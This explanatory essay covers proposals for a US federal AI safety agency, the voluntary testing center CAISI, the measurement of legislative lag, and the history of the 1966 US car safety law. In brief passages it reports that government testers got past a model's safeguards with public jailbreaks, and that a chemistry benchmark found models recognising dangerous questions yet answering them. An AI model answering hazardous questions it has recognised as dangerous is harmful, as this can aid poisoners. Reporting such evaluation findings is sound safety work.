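# Proposals for a national AI safety administration and the speed of legislative response to new technologies

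## What a national AI safety administration would be

A national AI safety administration is a proposed US federal agency that would set safety standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and decide whether each model meets them. In the stronger versions of the proposal, a company could not release a frontier model until the agency had approved it. As of December 2026, no federal agency has that job. The Commerce Department runs a small center that tests models when their makers agree, and several proposals would build on that center.

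"National AI safety administration" is a generic label modeled on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which administers the federal car safety law of 1966. Actual proposals go by many names. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes a "CAISI+", a much larger version of the Commerce Department's existing AI center. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would make the same center permanent as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, to be done by the existing center, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

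The comparison with cars is common, whatever the proposed agency is called. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, notes that NHTSA crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, while AI companies share details of their models with the government voluntarily.

### How a federal agency comes to exist and act

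Congress normally creates a federal regulator by passing a law that sets the agency's purpose and grants it particular powers, such as writing rules, demanding documents, ordering recalls or seeking fines. An agency has only the powers Congress grants it. If the law creating an AI agency did not include access to unreleased models, the agency could ask a company for one but could not require the company to provide it.

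Congress funds the agency through a separate process. It first authorizes a sum, which is permission to spend up to that amount, and then appropriates the actual money, usually a year at a time and often less than it authorized. Congress also decides whether to place the agency within a department or make it independent. NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation, so its head answers to a cabinet secretary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an independent agency, which means its statute allows the president to dismiss its heads only for cause.

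Once it has powers and money, the agency turns the general command in its statute into detailed, binding rules, a process called rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a draft rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. A company that thinks the rule goes beyond the statute can sue. The agency also tests products or inspects records to check compliance, and it penalizes companies that break the rules.

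Congress sometimes writes technical details into statutes, but it usually delegates them to an agency, for two practical reasons. First, few legislators or their staff know what the details should be. A crash standard, for example, has to set the speed of the test, the build of the dummy and the largest force its chest may take. Second, the details change, and an agency can revise its own rule, while amending a statute takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The second reason is particularly strong for AI, because a definition of "frontier model" based on the amount of computation used in training may cover the wrong models a few years later.

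President Trump delegated for the same reason in his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order covers models with advanced abilities in hacking and cyber defense but sets no threshold for "advanced". Trump left that to a classified testing process, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count.

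Delegation leaves many important decisions to unelected officials, and rulemaking can itself take years. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so if Congress wants an agency to settle technical questions, it has to grant that discretion explicitly.

### Certification, licensing, self-certification and audit

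People who call for "approval" of AI models may have quite different procedures in mind.

Certification is a formal finding, by an agency or a body it recognizes, that a product meets a set standard. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a new airliner once the maker has shown, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that the design meets the airworthiness rules.

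Licensing is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before doing something, such as driving a car. A closer comparison for AI is the rule that a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the agency checks and penalizes afterwards. The United States regulates car safety this way. The manufacturer states on a label on the frame of the driver's door that the car meets federal standards. NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale. It buys cars, tests them, and can order a recall or seek fines if they fail.

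In a third-party audit, an outside firm examines the company and reports what it finds, as an accounting firm does each year with the books of a publicly traded company. A long-standing concern about this method is that the company usually pays the auditor.

Certification and licensing are easy to confuse because an airliner needs both, but a product can be certified without needing a license. The Energy Star label, for example, certifies that a refrigerator uses little electricity, but shops may sell refrigerators without it. An AI agency could likewise certify models without having the power to block their release, and leave customers and insurers to draw their own conclusions.

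One system can also combine all these methods. Under Federal Communications Commission rules, a company may not market a mobile phone in the United States without authorization. An accredited laboratory measures the phone's radio emissions, and a private body recognized by the commission reviews the results and issues the certificate. For equipment with no transmitter, such as a computer monitor, the supplier declares that it conforms. An AI statute could similarly require a declaration for ordinary models, and an outside audit and a government certificate for the few most capable.

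Naming the agency after NHTSA is therefore slightly misleading. A close copy of NHTSA would let companies certify their own models and would intervene after release. Requiring government approval before release would be closer to how the FAA or the FDA works. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts pharmaceutical companies, which must run clinical trials under a framework set by the FDA, with AI companies, which test their models privately. Hatheway also argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, but proposes funding a network of independent research institutes, at universities or nonprofits, to test models and publish the results, rather than creating a licensing agency.

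### The existing center, CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the United States now has to an AI safety agency. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop test standards and evaluate the most advanced models, according to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). NIST is a measurement laboratory that does not regulate, and it usually tests what companies choose to submit. Since 2017, for example, it has ranked facial recognition programs by accuracy, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025).

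The institute signed its first agreements with AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the two memoranda provided for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not make release depend on the results of its evaluations. The institute published its first evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. According to Brookings, the testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and got past its safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. The second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, appeared on December 18, thirteen days after OpenAI released the full model.

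The institute rested on an executive order and a departmental decision rather than a statute, so the next administration could remake it by announcement. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. In March 2025 Brookings urged Congress to authorize the institute permanently, which Congress has not done. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department directed the center toward "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave the center a task unusual for a safety tester, which was to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

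The center changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the literature predates the change and uses the name CAISI.

In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

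The center also develops tests with private partners. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built under a research agreement with the center. The answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway.

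When the center finds a weakness like that, it can tell the developer and advise other parts of the government. It cannot make the developer fix the model, delay the release or pay a fine, and it cannot demand a model from a company that declines to take part. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the center as a research unit that reports to the NIST director and that companies work with "on a voluntary basis".

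The order of June 2026 did not change this. Under its plan, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), the plan does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the plan, and NIST, the center's parent, has a consulting role. Some supporters saw the order as a first step. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make its protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

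The center is also very small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, Roll Call reported. Britain's AI Security Institute, its closest counterpart, has about eight times as much according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as much according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. I would not rely on either ratio, but the American center is far behind by both. The British institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that this is more than three times the American number, which implies about 30 people at CAISI. They work in six teams, and NIST listed none of them as hiring at the end of September 2026.

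Estimates of what the job requires are several times higher. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the tasks the administration has already assigned to the center would cost up to $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that its proposed CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the setup money would go to a computing facility secure enough to hold a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

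The center's leadership has been unsteady too. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The halt may not have been total, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. In October the administration was planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move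 to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

### Two questions about the proposal

The case for going further than CAISI depends on two questions. The first is whether a dedicated agency is a good idea, given how much testers can learn about a model and given alternatives such as lawsuits, private auditors and existing regulators. The second is whether the slowness of past legislatures shows that the agency is needed now. Supporters often point out that Congress took about seventy years to pass a federal safety law for the automobile, and argue that it must not wait when a technology moves faster.

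Whether Congress responds too slowly to new technologies and whether it should create an AI safety administration are separate questions. Someone who thinks Congress is always late might still prefer liability law to a new regulator. Some of the delay may also have been useful, if legislators spent it learning which harms were real. Slow lawmaking is a reason to give an agency broad powers early, before Congress falls behind, but it is also a reason to fear that Congress would take decades to fix a badly designed one.

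## How to measure legislative delay, and why it happens

Legislative lag is the time between a stated starting point in a technology's history and a stated legal response. The choice of points can change the result by decades, because most technologies have several candidates for each. The starting point might be the technology's invention, its first commercial sale, the first death it causes, its widespread public use, or a scandal that exposes its dangers. The endpoint might be the first law of any kind, the first national safety law, the opening of a dedicated agency, or the first binding standard for manufacturers.

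Suppose an inventor demonstrates a working jetpack in year 0. A company starts selling jetpacks in year 5, and the first rider dies in year 12. In year 15 one state passes a law that makes owners register. By year 40 a tenth of households own a jetpack. In year 55 a newspaper reveals that the makers knew about a deadly fault in the fuel valve. Congress passes a national safety law in year 60, a jetpack agency opens in year 62, and its first binding standard takes effect in year 65. The lags, in years, are:

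| Clock starts at | First law of any kind | National safety law | Dedicated agency | Binding standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 15 | 60 | 62 | 65 |
| First sale | 10 | 55 | 57 | 60 |
| First death | 3 | 48 | 50 | 53 |
| Mass use | −25 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Scandal | −40 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

A negative number means the law came before the starting point. All twenty numbers are correct, so a critic of Congress can say it took 60 years to pass a safety law, and a defender can say 5.

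The right way to measure legislative delay depends on the question. To judge how quickly legislators react to evidence, we should count from when they could have known about serious harm. To judge how much harm people suffered without protection, the number of users matters more than the number of years, since a technology can have few users for decades. Few people owned a jetpack in its first four decades, for example. The figure of about seventy years for the car counts from the first American cars in the 1890s to the national safety law, so it is close to the longest lag anyone could honestly report.

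The end point also needs a careful definition, because a statute can order an agency to write standards without containing any. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a test for robots that run on general AI models. Under this test, a lag ends when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or activates or delivers funded support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it. Liu also divides the lag into the time it takes to see an effect, to act on it, and to get help to the people affected. The division is useful because a government that cannot see a harm needs a different remedy from one that sees it but cannot agree on a response, even if their total lags are the same.

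### Attempts to collect lags

Few people have tried to collect these numbers. One early attempt is *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, which its author later posted on the forum LessWrong. It distinguishes "regulatory delay", the time a government takes to permit something already feasible, from "regulatory lag", the time it takes to react to something already in use. The author found that almost all research covered heavily regulated industries such as insurance, and so estimated three lags from case histories: more than 5 years for high-frequency trading, more than 6 for self-driving cars, and about 30 for computer hacking.

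All three estimates depend heavily on which events start and end the count. Hobbyists worked out how to make free telephone calls with tone devices in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about 20 years later, in 1986. Reaching 30 years seems to require counting until the 1990s, when prosecutors took hacking seriously. For self-driving cars, the count runs from 2005, when several vehicles completed a race organized by the Pentagon's research agency, to 2011, when a Nevada law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing the cars. But Google had lobbied for that law. By the notes' own definitions, Nevada was arguably ending a regulatory delay rather than a regulatory lag.

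High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, gives the widest range of lags. It became possible in 1998, and by 2013 Congress had passed no law to restrict it, a lag of at least 15 years. On June 10, 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published new rules that made exchanges pause trading in certain shares if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. That was about 12 years after high-frequency trading became possible, but five weeks after the "flash crash" of May 6, when share prices briefly collapsed.

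The author concluded that an AI could improve rapidly for five years or more without meaningful political control. Three hand-picked cases show that such a gap is possible but cannot show that it is typical.

A larger collection of cases would still be prone to selection bias, because researchers tend to look for technologies that already have a law and leave out those that don't. Suppose three of five dangerous technologies got a safety law after 5, 10 and 20 years, and the other two still have none after 40. The median delay is 10 years for the three with laws, but 20 years for all five. Statisticians call the cases without a law "censored" and have standard methods for including them.

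A sample for measuring delay should not include every unregulated invention, since most inventions need no law of their own. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the electric can opener. The natural choice is to sample technologies that did serious harm, but researchers must then judge which ones qualify before they start counting. Fame also distorts the sample, because people remember the long delay in regulating cars better than a hazard that an agency dealt with in a year.

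### Why legislatures are slow

A bill can fail at many points. In the US Congress, it normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each house, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the Senate floor vote. Both houses then have to agree on identical text, and the president has to sign it. If a bill has an independent 70 percent chance at each of these six stages, its chance of becoming law is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 percent. Unpassed bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, so if sponsors reintroduced this one every time, they would wait about 17 years on average for it to pass.

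In practice the stages are not independent, and a scandal can raise the odds at all of them at once. If the chance at each stage rose to 95 percent, the same bill would have a 74 percent chance of passing in a single Congress. This may be why legislation often seems to stall for decades and then pass quickly.

Organized industries also have more reason to fight a law than the people it would protect have to support it. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lost, but each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would write to their legislator over $10. Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). New technologies make the imbalance worse. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental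 and safety risks, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across the public.

Lobbying does not always delay a law, as Google's campaign in Nevada shows. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that well-organized companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Their lobbying may therefore affect what a law contains as much as when it passes.

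Congress also has little technical expertise of its own. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, notes that only 7 percent of members of Congress in 2017 and 2018 reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. At a hearing on quantum computing, one congressman told a witness that he understood about half of what the witness had said.

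It is less clear how much of the lag this explains. Congress was slow to regulate the car long before it had such an office. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also finds that formal technology assessment has rarely informed decisions about risks in advance, as it was meant to, and has often become a procedural requirement. More experts would probably improve the text of a bill, but opponents could still block it at all the same points.

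Congress also tends to wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, it inspects a sample of what agencies do, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions and complain, and steps in when someone does. Responding to alarms takes less effort than patrolling and wins more credit with voters. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument from the 1980s that members have little electoral incentive to do routine oversight, and adds that responding to an alarm attracts headlines.

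McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about the supervision of agencies, and Kreps extends the idea to lawmaking on new technologies. Kreps adds that the public rarely raises an alarm about these technologies. In the two decades to 2024, technology was not among the leading answers when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

The method works well for harms that people notice and can trace to a cause, such as an exploding fuel tank, but badly for a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later, because the victims do not know whom to complain about. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues more generally that when politicians rely on simple signals to oversee a complex field, regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent. If Congress mostly responds to alarms, its lags should be long when counted from invention and short when counted from a scandal, as with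 the jetpack.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes legal institutions as structurally unable to keep up. In the usual account, technologies develop ever faster while legislatures deadlock, agencies take longer to write rules and courts stay slow. This leaves some technologies with outdated rules or no rules at all.

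Part of the claim follows from arithmetic. Suppose Congress always takes five years to pass a law. The law arrives half a generation late if manufacturers redesign the product every ten years, and ten generations late if they redesign it every six months. Anyone comparing cars with AI therefore has to specify whether they are measuring delay in years or in product generations.

Bennett Moses accepts that new technology causes legal problems but criticizes the image of a race, which treats "law" and "technology" as two things moving along one track. The article separates four problems that people lump together:

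- A new activity may need a special law, such as a ban, a safety rule or a subsidy.
- Existing law may be unclear. When businesses adopted computers, for example, lawyers did not know whether a court would accept a printout as evidence.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little, because its drafters did not have the new technology in mind.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

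Legislative lag mainly measures the first of these. A judge can often settle an unclear rule without a new statute, so the law can develop even during a long lag.

Agencies have a pacing problem too. Dickinson describes "ossification", in which procedural requirements and the threat of lawsuits make rulemaking so slow that agencies rely on informal guidance instead. Delegating technical details to an AI agency would therefore not guarantee that the rules kept up with the models.

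### The Collingridge dilemma

A faster legislature would face a different difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects will be and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they can rarely do both at once. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his statement that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

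Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how Americans built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded gasoline. By the time these effects were obvious, the car was hard to change because other technologies had come to depend on it.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. He thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies.

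In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without forecasting how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have known that it was worth paying to monitor the air. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. In 1990, engineers could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of gasoline cars.

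Later experience supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Control was easiest where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as emitting a known pollutant. It also worked for nuclear power and civil aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but a few competent organizations could build in several layers of protection.

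Control was hardest where scientists had only recently discovered how the harm occurred, where the risk depended on how people used a technology, or where one name covered many different activities. The article puts AI in the last group. A law aimed at "artificial intelligence" as a whole could easily cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones.

### Whether delay is a fault

Waiting can be valuable because it brings information, but its value depends on whether people can undo what happens in the meantime. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being good and bringing in $10 billion a year, and a 20 percent chance of being bad and costing $30 billion a year. If it is released at once and nobody can withdraw it, the expected gain is $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over ten years. If a regulator instead holds it back for one year, learns which kind it is, and releases it only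 if it is good, the expected gain over the same ten years is $72 billion (80 percent of nine years at $10 billion). The year of waiting is then worth $52 billion. If withdrawal is easy, it is better to release the technology at once, learn during the first year, and withdraw it if it is bad, for an expected gain of $74 billion.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a more general version of this choice. A company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. Both scaling and the passage of time reveal whether the technology is dangerous. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best policy, judged by its worst case, is a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

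Companies go on selling a new technology while Congress waits, which people who defend legislative delay as a chance to learn sometimes overlook. In the example above, waiting amounts to choosing immediate release, which is worth $74 billion if Congress can act promptly on what it learns and $20 billion if it cannot. The speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also requires a regulator that can move the cap whenever it learns something, which is close to the opposite of a legislature that acts once in a generation.

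Regulators often catch up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then began to clean them up. It counts this as a success only where the environment can absorb the damage in the meantime without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly. Dependence on a technology can also be hard to reverse, even where the physical damage is not, because companies, workers and customers who rely on it will resist controls.

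Acting early carries a similar risk, because laws are hard to reverse as well. Opponents can block the repeal of a bad law at the same points where they can block a good bill. Dickinson argues that early statutes can lock in early designs, protect established companies and discourage experiments. One of Dickinson's case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. For years courts disagreed about whether the act made it a crime to use permitted access to a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question in 2021, thirty-five years after the act passed.

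Delay is easiest to defend when the harm is reversible, someone is gathering evidence, and a hasty law would be hard to fix. It is hard to defend when the evidence is already in and a law is held up only at points in the process where it can be blocked, or when the first serious accident could be irreversible. Legislators also learn little by waiting if companies don't have to report what goes wrong. A reporting requirement is a first law that legislators can correct fairly easily, since it produces evidence and is simple to repeal.

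### Who regulates while Congress waits

Most people count only what Congress does when they measure legislative lag, but much of the law that applies to a new technology is older than the technology. If a jetpack explodes in year 12, the rider's family can sue the maker under ordinary injury law, so the lag is zero if existing law counts. Dickinson argues that such general rules, including those on injury, contract and crime, can handle most of what AI does, and that judges can adapt them case by case.

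Kreps makes a similar argument about statutes. The Copyright Act of 1976, for example, became the framework for deciding whether AI companies may train models on other people's writing. On this view, Congress needs a new law only for something with no precedent, such as nuclear weapons in 1946.

Existing agencies can act quickly when they already have the power to do so, as the SEC did after the flash crash. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT under European privacy law, four months after OpenAI released it and before the European Union had finished writing its AI Act. States also often move before Congress, and by 2013 five had passed laws on self-driving cars.

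Kreps also counts public pressure as a form of regulation. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, a feature that showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. After nearly 70,000 people signed a petition, the company let users turn Beacon off. It later shut the feature down and paid $9.5 million to settle a class-action lawsuit. Kreps presents this as regulation without government, but the lawsuit relied partly on federal privacy statutes from the 1980s, so existing legislation contributed to the outcome.

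These substitutes all have limits. A court usually acts after someone has been hurt, and needs a victim who can show what caused the injury and a defendant who can pay. An agency can use only the powers it already has, and a state law may conflict with a neighboring state's or be overridden by federal law. These substitutes work well for harms that are frequent, visible and moderate in size. They work much less well for rare disasters, where damages could exceed the company's assets, and for products that should be tested before use.

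## The automobile and the federal safety law of 1966

The seventy years that supporters of an AI agency often cite began in 1896, when the Duryea brothers of Springfield, Massachusetts, built and sold thirteen cars of a single design. They ended on September 9, 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. State governments regulated drivers and roads from the start, but they left car design mostly to manufacturers.

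### Rules for drivers and roads

In September 1899 an electric taxi in New York struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar. He died the next morning, the first person in the United States known to have died after being hit by a car. Less than two years later New York began registering cars, and Connecticut set the first state speed limits, 12 miles per hour in cities and 15 outside them. Massachusetts and Missouri required driving licenses from 1903.

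Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900 and 23 million in 1930. Over the same period, annual traffic deaths rose from 36 to about 31,000. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called a national conference on street safety, which led to a model traffic code for the states. Some states also passed rules on headlights, brakes and safety glass. But the main approach was the "three E's": engineer better roads, enforce traffic laws and educate drivers.

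Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in the late 1950s. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’*, a skeptical account of the campaign for a federal law, credits the three E's with this fall of about 80 percent. But Americans were driving so much more that the number killed each year stayed between 34,000 and 39,000 throughout the 1950s.

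### The red flag law

Britain made the opposite mistake by passing a strict law twenty years before anyone built a practical gasoline car. The Locomotive Act of 1865 covered all self-propelled road vehicles, then mostly steam traction engines. These engines weighed several tons, broke up road surfaces and frightened horses. The act limited vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

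Parliament made the flag optional in 1878 but kept the speed limits until November 1896. It then exempted vehicles under three tons and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour. By then Karl Benz had been selling gasoline cars in Germany for years, and French companies led the industry.

The act deserves only part of the blame critics often give it for Britain's late start, because its limits were reasonable for a ten-ton engine and held back gasoline cars for about a decade at most. The more serious fault was that Parliament wrote limits suited to one machine into a statute whose definition covered all later ones, and then took 31 years to change those limits. A regulator with the power to adjust them by type of vehicle could have exempted light cars when they appeared.

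### From preventing crashes to surviving them

The three E's were meant to prevent crashes, but a small group of researchers studied why some people survived them. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a midair collision as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. In 1942 he concluded that the body can withstand very large forces if they are spread over enough distance and area. His group at Cornell University later collected reports of car crashes and found that people thrown out of the car were much more likely to die than people who stayed inside, so a latch that kept the door shut in a crash could save lives.

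A body moving at speed *v* that stops evenly over a distance *d* decelerates at *v*²/2*d*. At 30 miles per hour, a head that stops within 3 centimeters against a steel dashboard decelerates at about 300 times the acceleration of gravity. If a belt and a crumpling front end stretch the stop to 60 centimeters, the deceleration is about 15 times the acceleration of gravity.

In the mid-1950s doctors began to divide each accident into two collisions. First the car hits something, and then the occupants hit the inside of the car. According to Quillette, this idea appealed to doctors because they rarely knew what had happened on the road and treated only the results of the second collision. They asked manufacturers for padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and stronger latches.

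The theory also changed who could be at fault. If the driver's error caused the first collision but the dashboard caused the injury, then the company that designed the dashboard had some responsibility. Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1956 that injured people should sue manufacturers for unsafe interiors. In April 1966, however, a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that a manufacturer had no duty to design a car for collisions, because colliding was not the car's intended purpose. Another appeals court agreed with Katz in *Larsen v. General Motors*, but not until 1968. Injury law is supposed to cover the gap until Congress acts, but this ruling came two years after Congress had addressed the problem.

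Manufacturers also held back on safety because they believed it did not sell. They came to this view after Ford advertised safety features heavily for its 1956 models and Chevrolet outsold it.

Congress began to look at the car itself in 1956, when Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, opened hearings in a House subcommittee. Over the next eight years, Congress passed three narrow laws. Two set standards for brake fluid and seat belts. The third, in 1964, let the General Services Administration (GSA) require safety equipment in the cars it bought for the government. The government bought so many cars that the manufacturers, after some complaints, fitted nearly everything the doctors had asked for to all their models. Quillette takes this as a sign that the manufacturers were already reforming when the larger campaign began, but it is at least as good a sign that they reformed in response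 to government demands.

### The scandal and the vote

In December 1964 Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, read in the *New York Times* about the "second collision", in which a car's occupants strike its interior during a crash, and asked an aide to schedule hearings. They opened in March 1965 to a nearly empty room. Officials from two federal departments testified that they saw no need for a larger federal role. Daniel Patrick Moynihan of the Labor Department disagreed, arguing that changing a handful of car executives would be easier than changing 80 million drivers. Moynihan had already hired a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, to write a report on the subject, and Nader became the main adviser to Ribicoff's subcommittee.

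Reporters came to the hearings in July, when the chairman and the president of General Motors testified. Senator Robert Kennedy got them to say that the company had made $1.7 billion the year before and had committed about $1 million to outside research on crash safety.

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* that November. Its first chapter accused General Motors of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that could make the car roll over. The charge remains disputed, because government tests in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars. The book's argument about car interiors did not depend on the Corvair.

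General Motors hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his politics and sex life. After reporters found out, the company's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader on March 22, 1966, in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee and television cameras. The Senate passed a safety bill in June by 76 votes to 0, and the House passed its version in August, 371 to 0.

The detectives made it embarrassing for a legislator to side with the industry, though they added nothing to the evidence about dashboards. The death rate had also risen, after falling for four decades, from 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966, and more than 50,000 people died that year. The increase made it much harder to argue that the three E's were enough.

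The length of the legislative lag depends on the starting point. Congress passed the act 70 years after the first car sales, 67 years after the first death, 24 years after DeHaven's paper, 10 years after its own first hearings, and less than six months after Roche's apology. The 10 years after the first hearings are better evidence of a slow Congress than the 70 years after the first sales, because for more than half of those 70 years few people suspected that the design of a car's interior determined who survived a crash.

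### What the 1966 Act did

Until 1966, the states regulated car safety. The 1966 act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles and barred states from setting different standards on the same aspect of performance. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Congress gave the new agency less than five months to issue the first set. The agency met the deadline with about twenty standards, most adapted from the General Services Administration's purchasing rules and the industry's engineering standards. The standards applied to cars built from 1968 and covered seat belts, steering columns, windshields and door latches. The agency took its present name, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in 1970.

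The act's requirement that standards be "objective" makes self-certification possible, since a company can declare that its car passes only if it can run the agency's test and get the same result. The act also required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, including defects that violated no standard. In 1974 Congress required manufacturers to repair these defects free of charge.

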